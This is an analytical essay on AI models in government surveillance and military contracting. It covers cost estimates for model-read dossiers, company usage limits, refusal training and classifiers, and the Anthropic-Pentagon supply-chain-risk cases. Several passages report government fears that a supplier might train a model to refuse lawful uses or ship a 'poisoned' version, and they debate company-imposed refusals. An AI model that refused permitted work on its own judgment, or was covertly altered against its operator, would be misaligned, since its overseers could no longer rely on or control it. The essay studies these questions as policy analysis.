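The difficulty of analysing data was an unwritten protection in much of surveillance law, but not all of it. *Miller* and *Smith* rested on the risk of disclosure that customers took when they shared information with a company, and would have come out the same way even if the records had been easy to search. Congress also expected analysis to become easier. Worry about government computers helped produce the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. The Act has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement.

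A rough calculation helps test the claim that models make analysis cheap. Suppose an agency holds dossiers on a million people and wants a short summary of each. At one hour per dossier, analysts would need a million hours, or 500 working years of 2,000 hours. If each dossier contains 20,000 tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text), or roughly 15,000 English words, a model would have to read 20 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, that would cost $60,000.

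Actual prices vary around that figure. Among the models Anthropic released in late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a list price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. The table assumes summaries of 500 tokens and analysts who cost $50 an hour. Its last column applies the same calculation to about 270 million people, roughly the adult population of the United States.

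| Reader | Reading a million dossiers | Writing the summaries | Total | Total for 270 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Included in total | Included in total | $50 million | $13.5 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $100,000 | $12,500 | $112,500 | $30 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 | $6 million |

Running a model on a classified network may cost several times the list price, and the agency would still have to buy and store the data. Neither expense would change the comparison much, because even at ten times the list price, Opus would cost about a fiftieth as much as the analysts. If each dossier took a minute and the agency ran a thousand at once, the model would finish all one million in about 17 hours.

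Checking the results still takes a lot of analysts' time. If 100 of the million people are of real interest and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 10,000 false leads. Clearing them at an hour each would take five working years. An agency that skipped the checks would save that time, but the 10,000 people wrongly flagged would suffer the consequences of the errors.

Some of this was possible before language models. The Court observed in *Carpenter* in 2018 that police could search location records with "just the click of a button." Language models add the ability to read text, speech and mismatched records, which older software handled badly.

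The remaining argument is that individually lawful acts can add up to something the law was supposed to stop. The government's own intelligence office conceded part of this when it wrote that seemingly harmless data can threaten privacy and civil liberties once there is enough of it and the software for analysing it improves (ODNI, 2024). The Supreme Court has also said that the Fourth Amendment exists to obstruct "a too permeating police surveillance", which would seem to include keeping a file on every adult.

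As a statement of current law, the claim is much weaker. Some judges and scholars have proposed a "mosaic theory", under which many small acts of surveillance can together amount to a search. The majority in *Chatrie* instead protected one kind of data, phone location, regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" involved. That helps someone whom the police track for two hours, but it offers little to someone about whom an agency has combined ten thousand unprotected records, because the number of records doesn't affect whether they are protected. In 1983, when a defendant warned that police might one day follow any citizen around the clock, the Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might then apply. Until it says which principles, an agency can combine such records and plausibly call it a lawful use.

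### Why the government says the law should decide

The government can accept that the law is out of date and still reject Anthropic's conclusion. If surveillance law has gaps, they should be filled by legislators, who can hear from investigators and the people under investigation, and by judges, who have to give reasons. Alito similarly argues in his dissent that legislatures have primary responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation. They have sometimes acted on it, as Congress did when it passed a statute on bank records two years after *Miller*. A supplier hears no witnesses, and because it has to write its rule without knowing what the agency is working on, it may well block a search for a foreign spy along with a search for protesters.

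An "any lawful use" clause also has an advantage that its critics tend to overlook, which is that it becomes stricter when the law does. To the extent that *Chatrie* applies to the Pentagon, the contracts it signed in May 2026 became stricter on June 29 without anyone renegotiating them. Contracts with a fixed list of prohibited uses would not have changed. The clause also becomes looser if Congress repeals a protection or a court narrows one.

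Until a court rules, an agency's own lawyers decide what "lawful" means, often in secret, and they work for the executive. Courts rule only on the cases people bring, and few people learn that an agency has bought their data. Even in an open criminal case the process is slow. Police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant in June 2019, and by the time the Supreme Court ruled seven years later, Google had moved the location records onto users' own phones and could no longer answer such a warrant. Congress could act faster, and Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, urges it to because abuse of bought data no longer looks like a theoretical risk. But Congress has known about the purchases for years and has passed none of the bills to restrict them. Whether that reflects a decision to allow them or ordinary deadlock, the purchases stay lawful until a court or Congress says otherwise.

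### What counts as mass surveillance

Anthropic wanted to rule out "mass surveillance of Americans" whether or not the law permitted it. That limit is hard to apply to several common cases, even if everyone agrees that "mass" means without individual suspicion.

Suppose the FBI buys a month of location data for every phone in Denver. That is mass surveillance as soon as the data arrives, because the bureau suspects almost none of the owners. If an agent then uses a model only to trace one kidnapping suspect through the data, the agent could truthfully say that nobody used the model for mass surveillance. A limit on the model wouldn't prevent the purchase. Someone would have to regulate the buying of such data, which a supplier of language models is in no position to do.

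Public posts are a harder case. Anyone may read them, and most people would not call it surveillance when an agency uses a model to scan every post in a flooded town for people asking to be rescued, though it is analysing data about thousands of people it doesn't suspect of anything. If the agency uses the same model on the same posts to record each author's political opinions, it produces the sort of file that the Privacy Act restricts. The two cases involve the same number of people but differ in whether the agency keeps a record on named individuals and what it wants the record for, so a workable limit would have to mention both. It would also have to define "public" carefully. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (2023), a report in the record of a House hearing, found that agencies often use the terms "open source" and "publicly available" when seeking to buy data from brokers. An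 exemption for public information could therefore also cover the Denver location data.

A limit that protects only "Americans" probably leaves out visa holders. The foreign student in Chicago probably has Fourth Amendment rights, because the Supreme Court has tied those rights to a person's connection with the country. But the student is not a United States person under Executive Order 12333, and the Privacy Act doesn't cover students on visas. Anthropic's explanations of its exception referred both to "Americans" and to "U.S. persons", and the student is probably outside it on either wording. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. There are arguments for treating them differently, since a government may vet the foreigners it admits. But a model that reads their messages will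 usually also read the replies from their American friends.

In the last case, investigators look at the people a suspected bomber calls. This is ordinary detective work, and nobody would call checking 200 contacts mass surveillance. If each contact has 200 contacts of their own, and none overlap, the next step covers 40,000 people and the one after that 8 million, though only the person at the centre is individually suspected. Human analysts would take 20 working years to read 40,000 files, so an investigator had to choose which contacts mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 could read and summarise them all for about $4,500, which would remove the need to choose. A drafter who wanted to preserve that choice could cap the number of steps, or require a written reason for each person whose file the model opens.

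## Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies an AI model can try to prevent an agency from using it to build files on lawful protesters, even where the law permits this. The company can train the model to refuse, run software that detects or blocks forbidden requests, or prohibit the practice in its contract.

### Refusals, classifiers and contract terms

Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting its weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If refusals score well when someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse those requests and similar ones. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so it remains when the model is moved to a classified network. But a model has little information beyond the text it receives, so it can't check whether a court approved a wiretap. A request to summarise one person's messages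 also looks the same whether an agency sends one such request or a million, so refusal training is a poor way to stop mass surveillance.

A customer can also ask for a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause. A government lawyer initially confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

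A classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores how likely prompts or answers are to break a rule. The developer can set it to block anything above a certain score or to flag it for a person to check. Suppose an agency sends 20 million prompts, of which 2,000 break the rules, and the classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would find 1,800 violations and raise about 100,000 false alarms. If it blocks, analysts lose about 100,000 legitimate answers, some of them urgent. If it only flags, someone with a security clearance, who may not work for the developer, has to read everything it flags.

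A contract can forbid using a model for a particular purpose, which neither of the other methods can do reliably. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers ordinary customers, allows the company to warn users who break the rules, slow their access or end it, but the company must first find out about the violation.

The commercial version of Claude has all three protections. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither block nor see the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. The two prohibitions that Anthropic later refused to give up therefore depended on the contract alone. The effect became clear during the Iran war, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day. He said he did not know, according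 to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### What five companies have agreed to

Most of the Pentagon's AI contracts are secret, which makes them hard to compare. The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. By September 2026 the government had released only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's. That July, Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight suppliers had signed the same terms and whether he had offered any of them wording that he had not offered Anthropic.

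Anthropic's public policy is strict. The version in force since November 12, 2026 forbids tracking people without their consent, whether live or from existing data, and using Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or arrest. It also forbids arming drones. These details come from IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Verge. But government customers can get different terms. The March version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allowed Anthropic to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judged the safeguards adequate, and the November version has a similar exception. The public policy therefore doesn't reliably show what terms a particular agency has agreed to. The Pentagon's version already had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and when the department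 demanded a clause allowing any lawful use, Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it contains language against using the model for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It isn't clear whether that last phrase applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, mass surveillance under human oversight would be acceptable. Google's public statement, which 9to5Google reproduces, has the same ambiguity. The agreement also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", so it is doubtful that the language binds the Pentagon at all. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress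 stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

Less is known about xAI and Microsoft. xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's May agreement covers "lawful operational use", according to the Pentagon's announcement (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026). Microsoft said in 2025 that its standard terms forbid storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, but the announcement does not show whether the Pentagon accepted that term.

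| Company | Surveillance | Weapons | Who controls the technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (January 2026) | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon, once it has the model |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with bought data | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
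| Google | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, with a possible exception for supervised use | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must adjust them on request |
| xAI | Any lawful use; no stricter term is public | Any lawful use; no stricter term is public | Not public |
| Microsoft | Lawful operational use; no stricter Pentagon term is public | Lawful operational use; no stricter Pentagon term is public | Not public |

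### What OpenAI's agreement adds to the law

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses and an amendment of March 2. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes", with several exceptions.

The exception for weapons adds very little. It forbids the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American statute requires human control of autonomous weapons in war, and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 need not mean that a person approves each strike. The clause does mean that OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke its own policy using the company's model, whereas outsiders can rarely get a court to enforce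 a directive.

OpenAI also maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. This would be valuable because the department couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting a directive, though new laws could still tighten them. The published wording only partly supports this reading. It cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a court might well read that as the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model. Another part of the contract may settle the question.

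On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Almost any rule would make the monitoring constrained, and an agency could argue that data anyone can buy is not private. After widespread criticism, OpenAI negotiated the amendment, under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepts that this ban covers deliberate tracking through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

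The part about bought data goes beyond existing law. A Pentagon analyst who used the model to follow an American through purchased location records would breach the contract without clearly breaking any statute. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could exempt information about Americans that the department picks up while looking for someone else. The amendment also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the promise to what the law already requires. It still does not protect the foreign student in Chicago.

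Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service (The Intercept, 2026). OpenAI says that supplying them would require a new agreement. This exclusion may matter more than any of the agreement's wording, since the NSA is the military agency with the most data to analyse. But the amendment's published text does not include the affirmation, and a new agreement could be as secret as the present one.

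OpenAI relies less on the contract than Anthropic did. It says it runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee the model. If this works as described, OpenAI could notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed. Outsiders can't check this, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract document that The Intercept obtained.

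The company also argues that its cloud-only arrangement makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one when a model in a data centre picks targets and sends them to drones that fly themselves.

Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was writing about a rival that had just taken over his company's work. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that observers suspected the safeguards were weak or even ineffective, because Hegseth had refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. The published weapons clause largely supports this suspicion, but the amended surveillance clause is stronger than they expected.

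### How the terms have moved

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then replaced its list of prohibited uses with broader rules that still forbade developing weapons but no longer mentioned the military. It described the new version as clearer and did not point out the deletion, which The Intercept reported. Eighteen months later OpenAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and by March 2026 it was defending an agreement for classified networks.

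In 2018, Google promised not to build weapons, which it defined as technologies mainly meant or used "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also promised not to build surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed both promises from its AI principles in February 2025. In the new text, it committed to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. This is a serious argument, and many critics of the old promises found them naive, but Google replaced specific prohibitions with a general commitment that leaves it to judge each case.

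Anthropic has loosened its terms for intelligence agencies and offered to loosen them further during the talks with the Pentagon, but it also made its public rules on weapons and surveillance more detailed. When it rewrote its law enforcement rules in 2025, Anthropic said that the change "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of the latest changes as clarifications. That may well be accurate, but customers have to compare the versions themselves to find out. Anthropic gave them time to do so by publishing the new policy five weeks before it took effect.

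The four companies that won Pentagon prototype contracts in July 2025, including Anthropic, agreed to refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Autonomous systems are not necessarily weapons, but Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits these companies say they have placed on the military.

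### Two suppliers that refused

Google made its 2018 promises in response to protests by its staff. The Pentagon had hired the company for Project Maven, which then used image recognition to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would finish the contract, which ran until March 2019, but not renew it. It published its AI principles a week later.

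The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and the project grew into the targeting system that American forces used in Iran. It is hard to tell whether Google's departure delayed the project. The refusal had more effect within Google, where the ban on weapons work lasted almost seven years. But the staff seem to have lost much of their influence. More than 600 of them signed a letter in 2026 urging the company not to make its classified agreement with the Pentagon, but the company went ahead. Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Google still turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

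Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit similar to the NSA, in the middle of a contract. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft ordered a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story. Smith said the reviewers had not read any of the customer's data and had relied on Microsoft's own business records, including figures for the Israeli defence ministry's storage use in the Netherlands.

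This case mainly involved storage rather than a frontier model, but it shows what a supplier can do when it runs the servers. Microsoft could see unusual consumption without opening any files, and it could switch off the service. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had published the story. An earlier review, which it announced in May, had found no evidence that its technology was being used to harm people in Gaza. The surveillance could also continue after Microsoft stopped taking part. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

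### A seller's freedom to refuse

The simplest argument for company limits is that a company may decline work it thinks wrong. If it may refuse to sell a model at all, it may also refuse to sell it for some purposes, which is a smaller refusal.

The government can accept the first premise and deny the second. On this view, a partial refusal can interfere with the state more than a complete one. If a company refuses altogether, the Pentagon can plan around another supplier from the start. But if it sells with conditions, its preferences become part of military operations, which no voter gave it a mandate to shape. Wei and Shu describe how this could happen without bad intentions. A supplier can change how a model behaves in its next version or hold back the information an operator needs to work out why the model refused. More slowly, officers and procurement staff may get used to what one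 model will and won't do, until they treat the supplier's policy as normal practice.

This is a good reason to object to hidden or shifting conditions. It is less persuasive against a written prohibition that both sides agreed to before the work began, because the department knows about it and can use another model for the forbidden task. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

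The reply fails if the company decides case by case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. Even if they meant this as flexibility, an officer who has to phone a company in the middle of an operation is asking for permission, which is very close to the veto that Hegseth objected to. A rigid prohibition is therefore easier to defend than one the company can waive, even though it may block a use that everyone would have approved.

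### Knowing how a model fails

The argument from expertise starts from the claim that using a model safely requires knowing how it fails. The developer, which trained and tested the model, often knows this best, so it should be able to rule out uses the model can't handle. Amodei made this case to the Pentagon in January 2026, writing that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations.

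The Pentagon's 2025 contracts asked all four developers for "risk forecasting", on the grounds that they could help it avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that the companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured speculative dangers that make their products seem powerful. She wants independent assessors instead, and calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI companies decide questions of life and death.

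A seller that tells a paying customer its product is not good enough is usually speaking against its own interest, so its warning is more believable than a sales pitch. This doesn't fully answer Khlaaf, because a reputation for caution may attract other customers. An engineer who knows that a bridge will fail under heavy lorries should say so and refuse to certify it, but that knowledge does not give the engineer the authority to write traffic laws. The argument that a model is not good enough also does not support a ban on a use the model can handle well.

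### A stopgap until there is a law

The remaining argument is practical:

1. Some uses of AI against citizens or in war are legal but should not be.
2. Congress is unlikely to forbid them soon.
3. A company can prevent some of those uses in the meantime by refusing to supply them.
4. So it should refuse until Congress acts.

People will disagree about the first premise, and legislatures exist to settle such disagreements. The third premise is the weakest. OpenAI took Anthropic's place on the day of the break, and eight companies had signed by May. If every American developer refused, an agency could download an open-weight model. The model wouldn't need to be very good, since summarising a dossier is easier than most of what frontier models do.

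Replacing a supplier still takes time and money, and a supplier's refusal can improve the terms its replacement signs. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its conditions to every AI company, and within days it had the clause on bought data. It is hard to say how much Anthropic's refusal contributed to that, because critics were also attacking OpenAI's wording. But the refusal started the public argument over mass surveillance, and without that argument OpenAI would probably have had less reason to ask for the change. On this account, the refusal did little to stop the use, but it made both sides state publicly what they would accept.

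Even when company limits work as a stopgap, they last only as long as the company wants them to. OpenAI removed its ban on military use without announcing the change. Companies can also use their discretion to help with secret surveillance instead of blocking it, as telephone companies did for the NSA for years without telling their customers. Defenders of company limits point out that a signed contract is firmer than a website policy because the company can't change it alone, but the other party to the contract is the agency that wants the limit gone. A company could make quiet changes harder by publishing its government terms and giving notice before it weakens them, as Anthropic does for its public policy. Classified work would limit how much the company could publish, though a bare list of prohibited purposes would rarely reveal an operation.

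Company limits that serve as a stopgap may also make legislation less urgent. Google kept its ban on weapons work for almost seven years, and Congress passed no law against lethal autonomous weapons in that time. The ban probably had little to do with Congress's inaction, but no such law was in place when Google dropped the ban.

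## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

For about two years, the Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's usage limits without treating them as a security problem. In that time it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic to drop all its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

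### The ultimatum

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to March 4. Anthropic was willing to give up most of its limits, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Besides complaining that the law on surveillance was outdated, it gave a technical reason for that limit, warning that using Claude could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

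The emails stayed polite, but both sides argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 added to the distrust. News reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection to the use. The government's records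 don't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the law or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, though a commander could reasonably be uneasy about a supplier that asks questions about a secret raid.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from working with it. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

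The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. It is unclear whether it could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that a ban on certain military uses isn't a regular term of sale. Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so neither court had to decide.

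The two threats are easier to reconcile than they seem, although one implies that Claude is essential to national security and the other that its supplier endangers national security. A department that depends on a product has more reason to fear an unreliable supplier, and it can respond either by forcing the supplier to cooperate or by ending the dependence. But forcing cooperation makes little sense if officials believe the supplier might secretly sabotage the product, because a company made to work against its will has more motive for sabotage.

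On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

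The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the determinations the next day. Michael argued that a routine negotiation had turned into a security threat because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, used the press against the department and questioned a live operation. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei another contract draft with the comment "I think we are very close here". Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

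### Why two courts heard the case

Hegseth relied on two statutes that each let him exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. The government had rarely used either. The legal publication Lawfare found only one earlier use in public reports, from September 2025.

Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global electronics industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A company can challenge a designation under this statute in federal district court.

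The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and could reach contracts across the federal government. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under this Act has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Congress gave that court sole authority to review such exclusions, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California.

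| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions to or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Request for early relief | Granted, March 26 | Refused, April 8 |
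| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25 |

The courts disagreed from the start. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation while her case continued. The D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. In an order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. From April, one designation was blocked and the other was in force.

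### Judge Lin's judgment

Lin found on August 27 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government didn't dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that a contract negotiation isn't protected speech and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without publicity.

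Much of Lin's evidence on motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The government argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating after Amodei's statements if it had wanted to punish him for them. Lin concluded instead that officials had made a public example of the company while still hoping for a deal. The continued talks suggest that the contract terms mattered to the Pentagon, but they are harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

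The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that it had gone well beyond a customer's role by barring Anthropic from all federal work and ordering private companies to shun it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient toward the government. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

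Her second ground was due process. The government can deprive someone of a legal right only after notice and a chance to respond, unless an emergency prevents it. Lin held that the government triggered this protection when it branded Anthropic a security risk and took away its right to compete for federal contracts. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Notice would have been useful because Michael's memo rested on a factual mistake. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but the government offered no evidence of this, and its lawyers dropped the argument.

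They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was the department's lack of trust in the company.

She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. On her reading, the statute covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but the identical letters he sent to six committees did not explain this. Under the Pentagon's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did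 it instead while he was negotiating the contract.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. It won one significant point when Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products. She objected to how and why he had done it. The permanent injunction still allows agencies to lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

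Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objected that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026). That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but to defend the orders that Lin struck down, the government also needed a reason to extend them to civilian agencies and to companies' unrelated business.

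### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny, an AI news site, quotes their reasoning at length.

The majority's main argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Under the Act, a supply chain risk can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product is built or works and thereby "deny" its function.
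2. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do through the training of each new version.
3. The company had refused to allow some lawful military uses, so the Pentagon had reason to expect that it might use this influence to prevent them.
4. Nothing in the definition requires a bad motive, so it covers a supplier that does this on principle.

The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

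Anthropic replied that it has no way to switch off a deployed model. The majority considered this irrelevant because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and will eventually need new versions. The judges had raised a related concern at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried the model "might not work in ways the government wants" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

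Lin had given two answers to this argument: that the Pentagon tests new versions, and that every developer's model is a black box. The first is only partly convincing, because tests can miss behaviour that appears in rare circumstances, and many such circumstances arise in combat. The second is stronger, because OpenAI and Google could also alter a future version without the Pentagon noticing. Unlike them, Anthropic had announced which lawful uses it would not support. The government can treat that as a warning of what the company might train Claude to refuse, but a company that intended to sabotage its customer would have been wiser to sign the contract without announcing its objections.

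The Act also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. The exclusion the judges reviewed is easier to defend than Hegseth's original post because it concerned Claude's use in the department's systems, by its staff or contractors.

The government had claimed that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic notice first. The majority held that the circumstances justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards, and that any error under the Act was harmless. The department had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic had failed to change his mind then, it could not show that an earlier chance would have helped. But Hegseth had already publicly declared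 his decision "final", and an official who has done that may be much harder to persuade than one who has not yet decided. In the case before her, Lin had refused to assume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

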